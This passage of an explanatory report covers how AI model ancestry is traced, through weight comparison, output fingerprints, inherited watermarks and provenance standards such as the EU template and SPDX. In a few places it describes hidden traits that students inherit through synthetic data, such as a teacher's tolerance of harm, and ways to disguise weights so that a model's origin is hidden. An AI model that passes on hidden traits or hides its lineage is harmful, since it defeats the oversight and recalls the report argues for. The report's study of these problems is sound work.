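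If Llama 3.1 had a fault that Llama 3 lacked, anyone deciding whether SmolLM3 was at risk would need to know which page was right. The answer also affects which licence terms apply. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison, shows that Meta changed them between the two versions. The Llama 3 licence prohibits using the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* permits it, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must give it a name that begins with "Llama". Adhikesaven and colleagues note that it is unclear whether ratings used to train a filter count as output that improves SmolLM3.

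### The Claude link in DR Tulu

The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, an Ai2 system that answers questions from scientific papers. ScholarQA's code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Adhikesaven and colleagues concluded that DR Tulu had a Claude model in its ancestry.

This chain has only two links, but finding it required reading both an appendix and another project's code. The evidence is also weaker than for SmolLM3, because the published code shows only a default setting, which users can change. A log from the day Ai2 generated the data would show which model was running. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that, in several cases, even the original developers had not known about the dependencies that ModSleuth found.

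### How much is missing?

Both systems can find only declared dependencies, so a model whose developer discloses little appears to have few ancestors. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies. They found 1,357 for Olmo 3 but 74 for Anthropic's Claude 4 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-4, most likely because those two companies disclosed less. In the smaller maps, especially those of closed models, an unusually large share of the links were to benchmarks used for testing, because the developers published little about their training data.

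A lineage graph needs to distinguish models whose sources are unknown from models that have none. Breed registries face the same limit, since a calf with no recorded pedigree may still carry an inherited defect. When developers train a new model on a closed model's output, the closed model's undisclosed sources become part of the new model's ancestry. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as uncertainty growing to a second layer.

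Even well-documented releases have gaps. The table compares ModSleuth's widest count with the hand-built maps.

| Release | ModSleuth | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 481 | 1,357 |
| Nemotron 3 | 1,023 | 429 |
| DR Tulu | 62 | 171 |
| SmolLM3 | 127 | 782 |

The counts are not strictly comparable. Hong and colleagues treated websites as sources but left out borrowed methods, while ModSleuth did the reverse. Hong and colleagues' Nemotron map also covers an earlier report on that model family. But such large differences, in both directions, suggest that neither list is close to complete. Hong and colleagues generally used one document per model or dataset, so they would have missed links that appear only in code.

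There is no complete graph to test either method against. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to make one by hand and gave up after many hours on a single model. They acknowledge that in their automated verification, Claude models both found the links and checked them, so the same misreading could occur at both stages. Checking the evidence also can't reveal an error in the document itself, as the contradictory Llama versions show.

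Careful developers can miss a link too. Ai2 wanted to keep Llama-generated data out of Olmo 3 because of Llama's licence, so it rebuilt some datasets with other teacher models and filtered Llama-generated samples out of another. Hong and colleagues still found prompts in Olmo 3's training data that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. The prompts came from Big-Math, the dataset through which Omni-Math problems also reached Caco-1.3M. They reached Ai2 through another dataset, OpenThoughts3.

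Reconstruction gets harder with time, because documents disappear and datasets change. For Olmo 3, Hong and colleagues recorded six sources that no longer existed or whose documentation they could not find. Ai2 also altered the public copy of one Olmo 3 training set after training, replacing some documents with a note that it had removed them, so that copy no longer exactly matches the data the model was trained on.

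### Recording lineage as the data is made

The program that requests text from a teacher model already has the model's identifier, the prompt and the settings. Saving them takes a few extra lines of code and a little storage. ModSleuth, by contrast, collected 36,187 pieces of evidence to support 9,112 links, about four per link, and still could not recover details that nobody had published.

Records made during generation would have settled the open questions in the cases above. Hugging Face's records would show which Llama model rated the pages, and Ai2's would show whether Claude was running in ScholarQA. If Caco-1.3M labeled each problem with its source dataset, its makers could tell which leaked problems came from DeepScaleR and which from Big-Math. Chang and Zhu's proof about identical items with different histories implies that no later analysis can reliably supply this information.

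Developers may regard their sources as trade secrets, but they could still keep a confidential record of which models generated their training data and search it when someone reports a fault in one of those models. The Angus association used breeders' pedigrees in the same way when curly calf syndrome appeared.

A record is no use if it gets separated from the text it describes. Hong and colleagues report that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false information that Claude 3 had made up. Anthropic found that it had accidentally collected Claude 3's outputs from the web and included them in the training data. Text copied from a web page usually has no record of the model that wrote it, and a developer who wants to hide which model's outputs it trained on can delete the record. In either case, evidence of ancestry would have to come from the trained model itself, for instance from a fingerprint.

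## Can ancestry be read from a model when records are missing?

A model holds some evidence of its ancestry even when its developer has published no records. If its weights are public, comparing them with other models' weights can often reveal which base model it came from. Its outputs can point to a likely teacher if the investigator has a short list of candidates. A teacher's developer can also mark the teacher's text in advance and look for traces of the mark in suspected students. But all these methods can fail, and none is yet as decisive as the DNA tests that breed registries use to check parentage.

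### The dispute over undisclosed distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). That November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

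Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Outsiders can't easily check who trained on whose outputs, or how much it helped. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that companies look for distillation mainly in records of requests to their models, such as IP addresses. Only the company that received the requests has those records, so a test of the finished model would give other people something to check.

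### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the model stays numerically close to its base model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) used this in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* to rebuild family trees from weights alone. For two models u and v with L layers, they measured the distance

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖,

where uₗ and vₗ are the weights in layer l. A small distance suggests that one model came directly from the other. It can't show which is the parent, because the distance from u to v is the same as from v to u. For that, they used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. Kurtosis tended to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so a parent should have a higher value than the models fine-tuned from it. An algorithm then chose the tree with the smallest total distance, with a penalty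 for links that contradicted the kurtosis.

In the invented case, the method should place Mentor and student A as siblings descended from Root, since each would be closer to Root than to the other. It would miss every link through training data.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on groups of 105 image models, each group descended from five unrelated base models. They recovered between 83% and 100% of the links, including their direction. The recovery rate was lowest for a group that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they made one mistake, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when it is a sibling. The method requires knowing whether each model's last stage of training was general or specialised, and it assumes every model has one parent.

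Developers often break the one-parent assumption by merging models, which means averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) handle merges in *modelDNA*. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.6 in the other and 0.3 in the merged model. If a is the first parent's share, then

0.2a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.3,

so a = 0.75. Many sampled weights together give a reliable estimate, and for one public merge the result was within 0.011 of the published shares. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of, say, 15 gigabytes, and it can return no verdict when the evidence is weak.

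Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its outputs, for instance by reordering the units in a layer. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) designed a score for relatedness that still worked after the disguises they tried. In a small test, it correctly sorted three related and seven unrelated public LLaMA-2 models. The score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which one descends from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent as a separate problem, to solve after other evidence has established that the models are related.

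### Identifying a teacher from behaviour

Comparing weights doesn't work for closed models or for students that share no weights with their teacher, but comparing outputs can. *PhyloLM*, which builds family trees from models' outputs, recovered known families among 111 open and 45 closed models with about 4,096 short queries per model. *TokenPrint* (2026) also compares outputs, and presents the similarities as hypotheses to investigate further. But two models can behave alike because they learned from the same teacher, so similar outputs aren't enough to identify a model's teacher.

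In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on text from five possible teachers. Measuring how closely a student copy's wording resembled each teacher's barely helped identify its teacher. They got better results by reducing sentences to their parts of speech and training a classifier on the most common four-word patterns, such as adjective–noun–verb–adverb.

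Rawat and colleagues got much better results by comparing a student with an earlier version of itself. They took text from each candidate teacher and measured how surprising it was to both versions. If ℓ is the average surprise per token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it, a teacher's score is

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student).

The invented figures below show why the earlier version matters.

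| Text from | Earlier version's surprise | Student's surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher X | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Teacher Y | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Y's text is more predictable to the student model than X's, but this was also true before training, perhaps because Y's text is simple. Training increased the predictability of X's text more than Y's, so X is more likely to be the teacher.

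| Experiment | Candidate teachers | Correct teacher named |
|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, GPT-2 students | 5 | 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task |
| Rawat and colleagues, their own students | 4 | 19 of 19 students |
| Rawat and colleagues, public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 7 of 7 students |
| The same public students, with R1's reasoning hidden | 10 | 0 of 7 students |

The last row matters because many companies hide their models' reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. The method also requires the probabilities that the student assigns to text, which many commercial services don't provide. Rawat and colleagues tested students with one main teacher in the last stage of training, and don't know which model the method would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another paraphrased it.

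It is harder to tell whether the true teacher is on the list of candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. When they set it using other students of the same teachers, they detected 13 of their 19 students and never named a wrong model after removing the true teacher from the list. When they set it without any students of the teacher in question, they named a wrong model in its place in 5 of 19 cases. An investigator who suspects an unfamiliar teacher would face the same problem.

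They also tried the method on models whose teachers are unknown. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. R1 also showed signs of o1's habit of using unusual characters, although three Google models that probably didn't learn from o1 showed a weak form of the same signal. For OpenAI's own GPT-OSS, the leading candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. This result is very uncertain, because the only earlier OpenAI model they could use as the main reference was the far older GPT-2 XL. GPT-OSS might also resemble the other two because all three learned from o1.

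Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Even a firm match wouldn't show how a company got the teacher's outputs. It might have queried the teacher millions of times, or accidentally collected the outputs from the web, as Anthropic did with text from Claude 3.

### Qwen's relatives among NVIDIA's models

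Researchers can check fingerprints against model families whose ancestry is documented. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Models don't have passports*, a study by the technology company Cisco and VAIL, a company that makes behavioural fingerprints. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents which ones it built on Alibaba's Qwen, which on Meta's Llama and which on its own base models.

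VAIL's fingerprint comes from running a fixed input through a model and summarising how the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. For each of 46 Nemotron models, the researchers found the 100 models with the most similar fingerprints in a catalogue of 1,159, and counted how many were Qwen models. They did the same with Cisco's fingerprint, which uses a model's weights, taking the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184.

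| Documented base model | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

Both fingerprints put the groups in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups at random 100,000 times, at most one shuffle gave an ordering as strong as the real one.

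The models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen's models than the catalogue would predict, although their weights were no closer to Qwen's than predicted. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, so that data could have made the behaviour similar without any shared weights. The study can't distinguish this explanation from chance or from differences between the two catalogues.

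The shares behind these averages also varied widely. Among the Nemotron models built on Qwen, the share of Qwen neighbours by behaviour ranged from 0% to 54%. Among those built on NVIDIA's own weights, it ranged from 1% to 38%. A model with a share of 25% could therefore belong to either group, and even a share of 0% doesn't rule out Qwen ancestry. Many of the models are also close variants of one another, so they provide weaker evidence than 46 independent cases would.

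All four authors work for the companies that make the two tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that fingerprints are useful. But Chang, Shah and colleagues state that similarity doesn't prove descent, and Cisco's own definition of provenance requires stronger evidence. Their results also complicate the usual account of the distillation dispute, because an American company openly built many of its models on Chinese ones.

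### Watermarks that students inherit

The developer of a teacher model can prepare for these questions by watermarking the model's text. At many points in a sentence, several words would work equally well, and the model normally picks one using a random number. Watermarking makes the choice depend on a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text still reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that new Claude models would watermark their text this way to comply with EU law. The watermark is weak in short passages, and in facts and code, where often only one word or symbol is right.

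A student that trains on enough marked text learns a faint preference for the same choices. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested how detectable this preference is. They trained 1,200 students, from 24 different starting models, on one teacher's maths solutions, which were marked with Meta's TextSeal watermark. Readers are unlikely to notice the mark, since people who compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in *TextSeal* (2026) preferred neither kind overall.

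Their test needs only text from the suspected student:

1. Calculate how training on the student's text would change the weights of a small model that has never learned from marked text.
2. Do the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key, and for text it wrote with each of 999 decoy keys.
3. Subtract the changes that text from ordinary models also produces.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the student's.

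If the student never learned from text marked with the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. At that threshold, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. An older method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

These students had learned only from marked text in their last stage of training. With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the mark. A commercial developer that mixes data from many sources could easily stay below that level. Further training on unmarked reasoning text also reduced detection to chance, even with the one-token watermark. The test usually missed a student trained on marked maths solutions when it used general conversation, so an investigator has to guess what kind of text the student learned from the teacher.

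A teacher model can leave traces in its students even if it only grades their answers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher wrote no answers for the students to copy, but its scores still passed on a detectable pattern in how they set out and solved problems. Watermarking the teacher's text would not reveal this kind of influence.

A watermark has to be in the text before a student model trains on it, so Claude's watermark can't help trace models that learned from earlier, unmarked text. The company that holds the key may also be the accuser, so a neutral body would probably need to hold the key and run the test for the result to persuade the accused.

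### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can also build tracing into its own model. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset a tag. The model learned every example both in its ordinary form and with a trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later adds the trigger to a question, the model answers and then gives the tag of the dataset it associates with that answer. With five datasets, the tag was right about 96% of the time.

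The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and fictional authors, so the subject alone often reveals the source. A separate small model that only classified the answers was correct about 98% of the time. Mo and colleagues found that their method still worked on single-letter answers, where methods that search for similar text failed, but the question still revealed the subject. A hidden trait would be a harder test. If a model trained on lists of numbers came to prefer owls, it would have to name the number dataset when answering a question about animals.

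Developers can't add this ability to a finished model without more training, and a dishonest developer could train a model to give false tags. The tags also contain only what the developer knew. Student C's developer could tag the encyclopedia pages, but the tag would leave out Mentor if the download didn't mention it.

### What parentage testing can do that fingerprints can't

Cattle records contain many mistakes, such as a farmer writing down the wrong bull. *Estimation of Pedigree Errors in the UK Dairy Population* (Visscher, Woolliams and colleagues, 2002) used DNA to estimate that about 10% of the pedigrees checked were wrong.

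DNA can expose such errors because inheritance follows a fixed rule. Take a marker with two versions, X and Y. A calf gets one copy from its sire, so a bull with two copies of X can't be the sire of a calf with two copies of Y, apart from rare mutations and laboratory errors. If the versions are equally common, an unrelated bull conflicts with the calf in this way at one marker in eight:

2 × ¼ × ¼ = ⅛.

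The chance that he shows no conflict at any of 100 independent markers is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000. If the recorded sire fails the test, the registry can compare the calf with other bulls whose DNA is on file and often find the right one. Close relatives of the true sire produce fewer conflicts, so telling two brothers apart takes more markers.

Models have no such rule, so a low similarity score can't rule out a teacher the way a few conflicting genetic markers rule out a bull as the sire. A student can learn a lot from a teacher and still reproduce few of its habits. A high score doesn't prove which model was the teacher either, because the candidates may have learned from one another or from a common source. The investigator may also not know the true teacher exists, and later training can erase the evidence.

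Comparing weights comes closest to a parentage test, because unrelated models are very unlikely to have nearly identical values for billions of weights. But it works only when one model was built from another's weights, and most of the documented links between models are through training data. For those links, a fingerprint match can justify testing a model for an inherited defect, but the lack of a match is no reason to skip the test.

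## What do provenance standards require developers to record?

No current law or standard requires enough information for someone to find every model trained on a given teacher's outputs. The European Union's compulsory template for describing training data comes closest among laws, but a developer who trained on a public synthetic dataset can complete it without naming the teacher that generated the data. Some technical formats can record the missing details but don't require them. Fingerprints can't rule out a model as the teacher, so without these records a developer has no reliable way to decide which models need testing.

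### The minimum record

Tracing a faulty teacher to its students requires knowing which datasets the teacher wrote or graded and which models were trained on each dataset. Different people usually know these two things. In the invented case, the laboratory that had Mentor write the maths problems knows the first, and the developers of students A and B know the second. Their records can be joined only if everyone uses the same identifier for the dataset. In on-policy distillation there may be no dataset, so the student's own record has to name the teacher.

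Those links would produce a list of students. The other entries in the minimum record help to decide which students are most at risk.

| Entry | Invented example | Use in a search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's name and exact version | Mentor 2, weights of 3 March | Separates the faulty release from sound ones |
| Generation date | 10 to 14 April | Catches an unannounced change to a model behind the same name |
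| Prompt or seed source | System prompt 7, exercises from a named textbook | Shows whether the fault could have come from the instructions or the source text |
| Filters and judges | Solutions scored by Judge 1, version 4 | Finds datasets that a faulty grader shaped |
| Dataset identifier | Maths set, version 2, with its hash | Connects the maker's record to the student's |
| Student's base model | Root, version 1 | Puts the students most likely to inherit a hidden trait first |
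| Known-defect status | Leap-year error: found. Owl preference: not tested | Passes on what earlier users discovered |

Like the Angus codes, the last entry has to name the defect and distinguish "not tested" from "tested and clear".

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) proposes a list that overlaps with this one. It includes the prompt and seed for synthetic data, who set the criteria for including or excluding data, and when they set them.

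### What the EU template asks about synthetic data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an openly licensed one, to publish a summary of its training content. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but the notice also mentions that users and companies may want to know about distillation.

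Section 2.5 of the template, on synthetic data, applies when a developer trains a model directly on another model's outputs, including its feedback during reinforcement learning. If the model that generated the data is on the market, the developer must name it and link to its summary where one exists. For any other model, such as an unreleased in-house teacher model, the developer only has to describe it.

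But section 2.5 leaves out models that only clean or enrich data. Public synthetic datasets fall under section 2.1 instead, which covers the datasets but not the models that generated them. Whether a summary has to name Mentor therefore depends on how Mentor's output reached the developer.

| Route from Mentor to the developer | Where the developer reports it | Must the summary name Mentor? |
|---|---|---|
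| The developer had Mentor write the data | Section 2.5 | Yes, if Mentor is on the market |
| The developer used an unreleased version of Mentor | Section 2.5 | No, a description is enough |
| The developer downloaded a large public dataset | Section 2.1 | No, only the dataset |
| The developer downloaded a smaller public dataset | Section 2.1 | No, and not the dataset either |
| The developer obtained a private dataset from someone else | Section 2.2 | No |
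| The developer's crawler collected web pages containing Mentor's text | Section 2.3 | No |
| Mentor rated human-written pages and the developer kept the best | Outside section 2.5 | No |

Students A, B and C all learned from public datasets, so their developers could complete the template correctly without mentioning Mentor. The last row covers cases like the Llama ratings used to build FineMath.

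The size rule in section 2.1 lets developers omit more. A developer has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type (text, for instance) used in training. A developer who trains a model on 2 trillion tokens of public text can leave out the name of any text dataset under 60 billion tokens. Even the 486-billion-token dataset that Niklaus and colleagues produced could go unnamed if the model were trained on more than 16.2 trillion tokens of public text.

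Post-training datasets are usually far smaller. If the examples in Caco-1.3M averaged 1,000 tokens, the whole set would contain 1.3 billion tokens, and a developer using more than about 43 billion tokens of public text could leave it out. Feng passed on a hidden trait with 250,000 examples, so a dataset too small to be listed by name can still transmit a defect.

The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Developers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A summary could list Mentor alongside two other generators without revealing that Mentor wrote nine-tenths of the synthetic text. Developers also don't have to record when a teacher model generated the data or which prompts it received. They must give a unique, versioned name for the model that the summary describes, but only a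 "name" for the models that generated its synthetic data.

A company that modifies an existing model must summarize only the training data it added and name the original model. Readers can then consult the original model's summary, if it has one. Otherwise they learn only the model's name, not which models generated its training data. The requirement applies only if the modification legally makes the company the provider of the resulting model, so some fine-tuned models will have no summary.

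### Enforcement and the first summaries

The obligation began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, so some older teacher models may have no summary before then. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used particular content, so it could miss a teacher model that the developer left out.

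Few developers had published summaries of their training content in the months before enforcement. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries up to 20 January 2026. They found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary.

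They scored these five documents on up to 242 points. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" covers whether people can access and understand it. The last two columns cover section 2.5 together with the short section on other data sources.

| Model | Overall transparency | Synthetic and other data: transparency | Synthetic and other data: usefulness |
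|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 100% | Not applicable |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 8.9% | 0% |

A developer that used no synthetic data can score 100% here by saying so, because the score excludes questions that don't apply. Bria's summary, for example, describes training only on licensed data. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a developer disclosed its teachers in detail. The scores measure how well developers answered the template's questions, not whether those questions are enough to trace a defect.

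SmolLM3 scored low partly because its summary omitted the field for data-generating models available on the market and put that information in the next field, which is for models that aren't. A person would probably notice this small mistake, but in a recall, a program searching thousands of summaries for a teacher model's name in the correct field would miss SmolLM3.

The summaries were also hard to find. There is no fixed place to publish them, so Blankvoort and colleagues had to use search engines and check model pages, company legal pages and technical reports. They recommend that the AI Office host every summary on one portal. Without something like it, even perfectly filled-in summaries would fail the test, because nobody could be sure of having searched them all.

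### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets online. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, the collection period, when the developer first used them, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data.

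The law requires the developer to say whether it used synthetic data generation, and allows it to add the purpose, but doesn't require it to name the model that generated the data. Synthetic data is now a standard part of training, so most developers of large language models would answer yes, and their answers wouldn't help identify Mentor's students.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. A company can use it to find which of its products contain a faulty component, much as a developer might look for the models trained on a faulty model's output. Governments and standards bodies are now extending SBOMs to AI.

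In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of about 50 elements for an AI bill of materials. These add to the elements for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and its foreign partners set out two months later in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 list covers more of the minimum record than either law does. Its main relevant elements are:

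- **Model description.** This includes lineage, with the models used for distillation or fine-tuning, and any known derivative models.
- **Model version, timestamp and hash.** These identify particular weights. If the producer gives no version, the record should state that it is unknown.
- **Dataset provenance.** This includes the origin of the data, the labelling steps and, for synthetic data, the methods used to create it.
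- **Dataset dependencies.** These include filtering and labelling tools, and any other dataset from which this one largely derives.
- **Vulnerability referencing.** This is a link to a database of known weaknesses in the model or system.

Most standards require developers to record only what a model or dataset was derived from, so an element for known derivatives is unusual. The developer of a teacher model could use that element to list the student models it knows about, but it would rarely know about students trained on a public dataset of the teacher's outputs.

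Synthetic data is again the weak point. A description such as "We prompted a language model and filtered the answers" gives the method but doesn't identify the model that generated the data. The dataset elements include an identifier and a hash but no generation date. Much of the relevant detail also appears only as an example of what an element could contain, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that none of the elements is mandatory.

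In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a voluntary list can't set a minimum standard. They also criticise elements such as "security controls" for being so open-ended that two organisations could fill them in quite differently. They want industry, open-source developers and security researchers to agree on a shorter list of information that developers can already provide consistently.

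SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main file formats for bills of materials, and both can describe AI models and datasets. In SPDX 3.0, a record can state that one item "generates" another, that a model was "trainedOn" a dataset, and that one model is a "descendantOf" another. Four statements would be enough for part of the invented case:

1. Mentor generates the maths set.
2. Student A is trained on the maths set.
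3. Student B is trained on the maths set.
4. Student A is a descendant of Root.

A program could follow these relationships from Mentor to both students and determine that only A descends from Root. SPDX also lets the record's author mark a set of relationships as complete, incomplete or unstated, so a reader can distinguish a model with no recorded teacher from one whose teachers are unknown.

CycloneDX has a model card with a place for training datasets, a pedigree section for ancestors and descendants, and a section for how a component was made. It can also list vulnerabilities. *Minimum Elements*, a software developer's attempt to match German government guidance to CycloneDX, puts training techniques in the model card and datasets in separate components. But details of how a model was created could go either in the model card or among general-purpose properties. If one company records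 a teacher model in the model card and another records it among the properties, a search that checks only one place will miss some student models.

### Records attached to the data

Most of these rules make the developer of a finished model responsible for the record, but that developer may not know where a dataset came from. Another approach is to attach the record when the dataset is created. *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed recording eight kinds of information: source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier for its provenance record.

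This could help student C's developer. If the laboratory had named Mentor under generation method, the developer would have received that name with the rewritten encyclopedia pages. An entry of just "AI-generated" would be less helpful. A record attached to a dataset can't list the models that people will later train on it, so it provides only the first of the two links, and the students' developers would have to record the second.

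OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards, is turning these proposals into a formal specification. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat sponsored the work (OASIS, 2025). The committee finished a draft on 7 May 2026 and took public comments until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The draft is meant to let software check a dataset's origin, quality and intended use automatically. That would improve on the EU's summaries, which are mostly narrative.

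Hugging Face's metadata formally covers less, but it already supports part of the search. A developer can list a model's base model and training datasets in its model card, and each dataset's page then shows the models that list it. If the maths set were on Hugging Face and both developers had listed it, anyone could find students A and B from its page in seconds. But the metadata has no standard field for the teacher that wrote a dataset, so finding Mentor would depend on the dataset's free-text description. Listing is voluntary, and closed models mostly don't appear. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a survey in which only 44.2% of models on the platform had a model card.

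### The standards against the minimum record

In this table, "room" means that a format can hold the entry but doesn't require it. The Data & Trust Alliance column describes the eight kinds of information in the 2023 proposal.

| Entry | EU template | AB 2013 | G7 list | SPDX and CycloneDX | Hugging Face | Data & Trust Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and exact version | Name only, for some routes | No | Partly | Room | Free text | Partly |
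| Generation date | No | Collection period | No | Room | Free text | Yes |
| Prompt or seed source | No | No | Partly | Room | Source datasets | Partly |
| Filters and judges | Only feedback used in training | Whether the developer cleaned the data | Partly | Room | Free text | No |
| Dataset identifier | Large public datasets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student's base model | Yes, if on the market | No | Yes | Room | Yes | No |
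| Known-defect status | No | No | Link to known weaknesses | Room | Free text | No |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The two columns for compulsory rules have the fewest useful entries, probably because lawmakers wrote those rules mainly to inform the public and rights holders, not to trace faults. The SPDX and CycloneDX column suggests that the technical problem is largely solved. A rule requiring developers to fill in a few existing fields consistently would achieve more than another format.

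### Why Cisco leaves synthetic data out

Recording a model's ancestors requires a definition of an ancestor. Under Cisco's published definitions, the Model Provenance Constitution, two models are related only if a chain of "weight derivation" connects them. The chain can consist of further training, distillation, a mechanical change such as compressing or merging models, or an exact copy. Shared training data, shared design and similar behaviour don't count. Chang and colleagues explain that formal distillation makes a teacher part of a student's provenance, but training on synthetic data alone currently does not.

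Cisco is strict because labeling two models "related" can lead to a licensing dispute or a security notice. If shared data were enough, any two models trained on Wikipedia would count as related, and reviewers would be overwhelmed by false alarms. Cisco wants a rule that gives different reviewers the same answer, so it treats models as unrelated when the evidence is unclear.

Distillation is an awkward fit, since it doesn't copy the teacher's weights either. Cisco probably includes it because someone deliberately trains a particular student to imitate a particular teacher, and official documents can confirm this. A synthetic dataset, by contrast, may pass through several hands and mix with other text until its user no longer knows who generated it. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data blurs the boundary and says it will revise the definitions as practice changes.

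The boundary between distillation and training on synthetic data is in the wrong place for tracing defects. Tang and Yen's Granite student models picked up a Qwen teacher's tolerance of harm from its answers alone. One reviewer might call that distillation and another might call it training on synthetic data, but the label doesn't change what the students inherited. Most documented links between models also run through training data rather than weights.

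The consequences of a mistake also differ. Someone wrongly accused of copying a model may face a lawsuit, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence first. In a recall, a mistaken warning about an inherited fault means the recipient has to run a test, while a missed warning leaves a faulty model in use because nobody thought to test it. A recall should therefore include doubtful links and mark them as doubtful.

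Chang and colleagues, two of whom work at Cisco, put models that generate data, labels, critiques or rewards in a separate category of influence on training. They suggest that a bill of materials could list these models alongside base models, merges and major datasets. This keeps Cisco's narrow definition for licensing and still records the links needed for a recall.

### Trade secrets and confidential registries

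Developers compete partly on their training data, so they have reasons to keep it private. A list of teacher models, prompts and filters could save a rival months of experiments. The European Commission accepted much of this argument. It says the template protects commercially sensitive information about data sources and about exactly how developers select data and train models, which is why the template requires so little information about synthetic data.

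The objection is weaker for teacher models on the market that a developer used directly, because EU rules already make developers publish their names, and adding the exact version would reveal little more. It is stronger for prompts and filters, which are more sensitive, but a developer could keep those in its own files and put only a hash in the shared record. If a fault appeared later, the developer could disclose the prompt to an investigator, who would recompute the hash to confirm that the prompt was the original.

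A confidential registry could go further, because a recall requires somebody to be able to search the records but doesn't require everybody to read them. It might work like this:

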